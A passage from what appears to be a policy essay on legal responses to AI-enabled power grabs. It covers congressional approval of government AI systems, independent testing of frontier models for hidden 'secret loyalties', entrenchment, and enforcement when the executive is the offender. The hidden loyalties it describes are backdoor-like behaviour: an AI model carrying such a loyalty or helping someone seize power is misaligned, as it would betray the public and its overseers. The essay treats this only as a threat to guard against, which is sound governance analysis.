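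If AI replaces the engineer and the colonel, the offence could also give AI agents a legal ground for refusing to insert a secret loyalty. *Law-Following AI* argues that the law should give AI agents duties about as broad as people's, and require developers to design agents that obey them. But without a law against inserting secret loyalties, an agent designed to obey the law would have no legal ground for refusing.

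The remaining position is to leave political actors to the ordinary criminal law and regulate AI developers and the government's own use of AI. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, sets out a detailed version for the United States:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home.
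2. The executive may develop and test AI for these purposes but may not deploy it without a specific law. Congress can approve low-risk types in advance, such as narrow AI systems.
3. To get approval, the president submits a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and who may use it.
4. Congress negotiates changes and votes. It can add an expiry date, or provide that breaking any condition cancels the approval.
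5. Officials who wilfully deploy a system without approval face civil and criminal penalties, as do vendors who wilfully help them.

O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system does the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the person in charge. His main example is a system that combines data the government already holds lawfully, finds thousands of unnoticed crimes and recommends prosecutions. A president could have it examine opponents and ignore allies without breaking a rule that anyone could easily enforce in court. Requiring approval before such a system is used avoids the need to prove the president's motive.

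Forethought adds structural rules that would have armed forces buy AI from several independent developers and prevent any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. American senators have proposed more limited measures. According to The Hill, Elissa Slotkin has a bill to limit the Defense Department's use of AI, and Adam Schiff said he would introduce one on AI in surveillance and warfare.

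These duties have two large advantages over an offence. They apply before anyone has tried to seize power, and they don't require anyone to decide whether a politician's ambitions are legitimate. Mistakes also do less harm. If 94 of every 100 inspections of military models found nothing wrong, the inspectors would have wasted some time, but nobody would have gone to prison.

They also have weaknesses. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and might hold back useful technology, or lack the expertise to judge it. He proposes a new congressional research office with separate majority and minority staff. A more basic problem is that a president whose party controls Congress might get approval for almost anything. Duties on developers can also give the executive power over them, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

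Even so, the duties are the better place to start, and they leave less for an offence to cover. A country that can already prosecute a self-coup may need only the fourth act, the ban on hidden loyalties, with the same intent requirement and exclusions. A country whose law protects the government from rebels but not the legislature from the president has a stronger case for adopting the whole clause.

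### What narrow wording misses

The clause could fail against the most common kind of power grab. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, citing research on democratic decline, says that democracies now erode more often through leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. It also describes a subtler AI version, in which nobody stops a court or falsifies a count. Officials still sign every decision, but the AI infrastructure determines which options they have.

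The exclusion clause widens the gap. If a ruling party votes to postpone an election for five years, the clause protects its members' votes, and the officials who cancel the count have legal authority to do so. A constitutional court might strike the law down, but this offence would not cover anyone involved.

A drafter could widen the wording to include such cases, but each step would also bring in more ordinary politics:

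| Wording | Power grab it would cover | Who else it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| "Stops a court from meeting" | Soldiers or a cyberattack closing the court | Very few people acting lawfully |
| "Removes a check on the executive" | A president dismissing every inspector and packing the courts | A government that merges two agencies or reforms a slow court |
| "Uses AI to become hard to remove from office" | A leader using AI to investigate opponents selectively | Any incumbent who runs a good campaign with AI |

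The third wording describes entrenchment, which may be the greatest danger but is lawful by definition. A judge would have to decide which lawful advantages were illegitimate. An incumbent could bring that charge more easily against an opposition party that governed a city than against himself.

Rules that ignore motive are better suited to gradual takeovers. If a president needs the legislature's approval every two years to keep an AI surveillance system, he has to defend it each time, whether he plans to use it to stay in power or only to fight crime. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly recommends that emergency AI systems end automatically unless someone renews them. A leader with a loyal majority can get every renewal, but he has to ask in public, and the opposition learns what the system does.

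### When the enforcer is the offender

A president who seizes power is unlikely to let his own justice department charge him. The same conflict of interest affects the inspection of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the American bodies positioned to check frontier models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or a company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. The executive also controls contracts, export licences and antitrust cases that AI companies care about, so a company might adapt its models to the government's wishes without being ordered to.

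The foundation proposes a testing body outside the executive, either within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or as a new agency. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. Companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to build a loyalty into a model could reply that the testers would find it. For that to be true, the testers would need the model's weights and training data, and detection methods would have to improve.

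Courts could also hear cases that the government doesn't bring. The Future of Life Institute's model bill lets both the state's attorney general and anyone who suffers a catastrophic harm sue. A power-grab law could let a legislator or candidate ask a court to stop a listed act, without letting them start a criminal prosecution. Rivals would file some weak cases, but a judge could dismiss them quickly, and the accused would not face arrest in the meantime.

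The time limit on prosecuting the criminal charge should not run while the suspect holds office, so that a usurper who stays for 15 years can still be prosecuted. A body outside the executive should keep copies of the logs from military and police AI, since there may be no human witnesses by the time of a trial.

None of this would work against a leader who already controls the legislature, the courts and the testing body, but a drafter can still avoid giving such a leader new tools. The clause creates no register, no power to designate organisations and no ban on membership, so even a prosecutor under the leader's control would have to put each opponent on trial separately.
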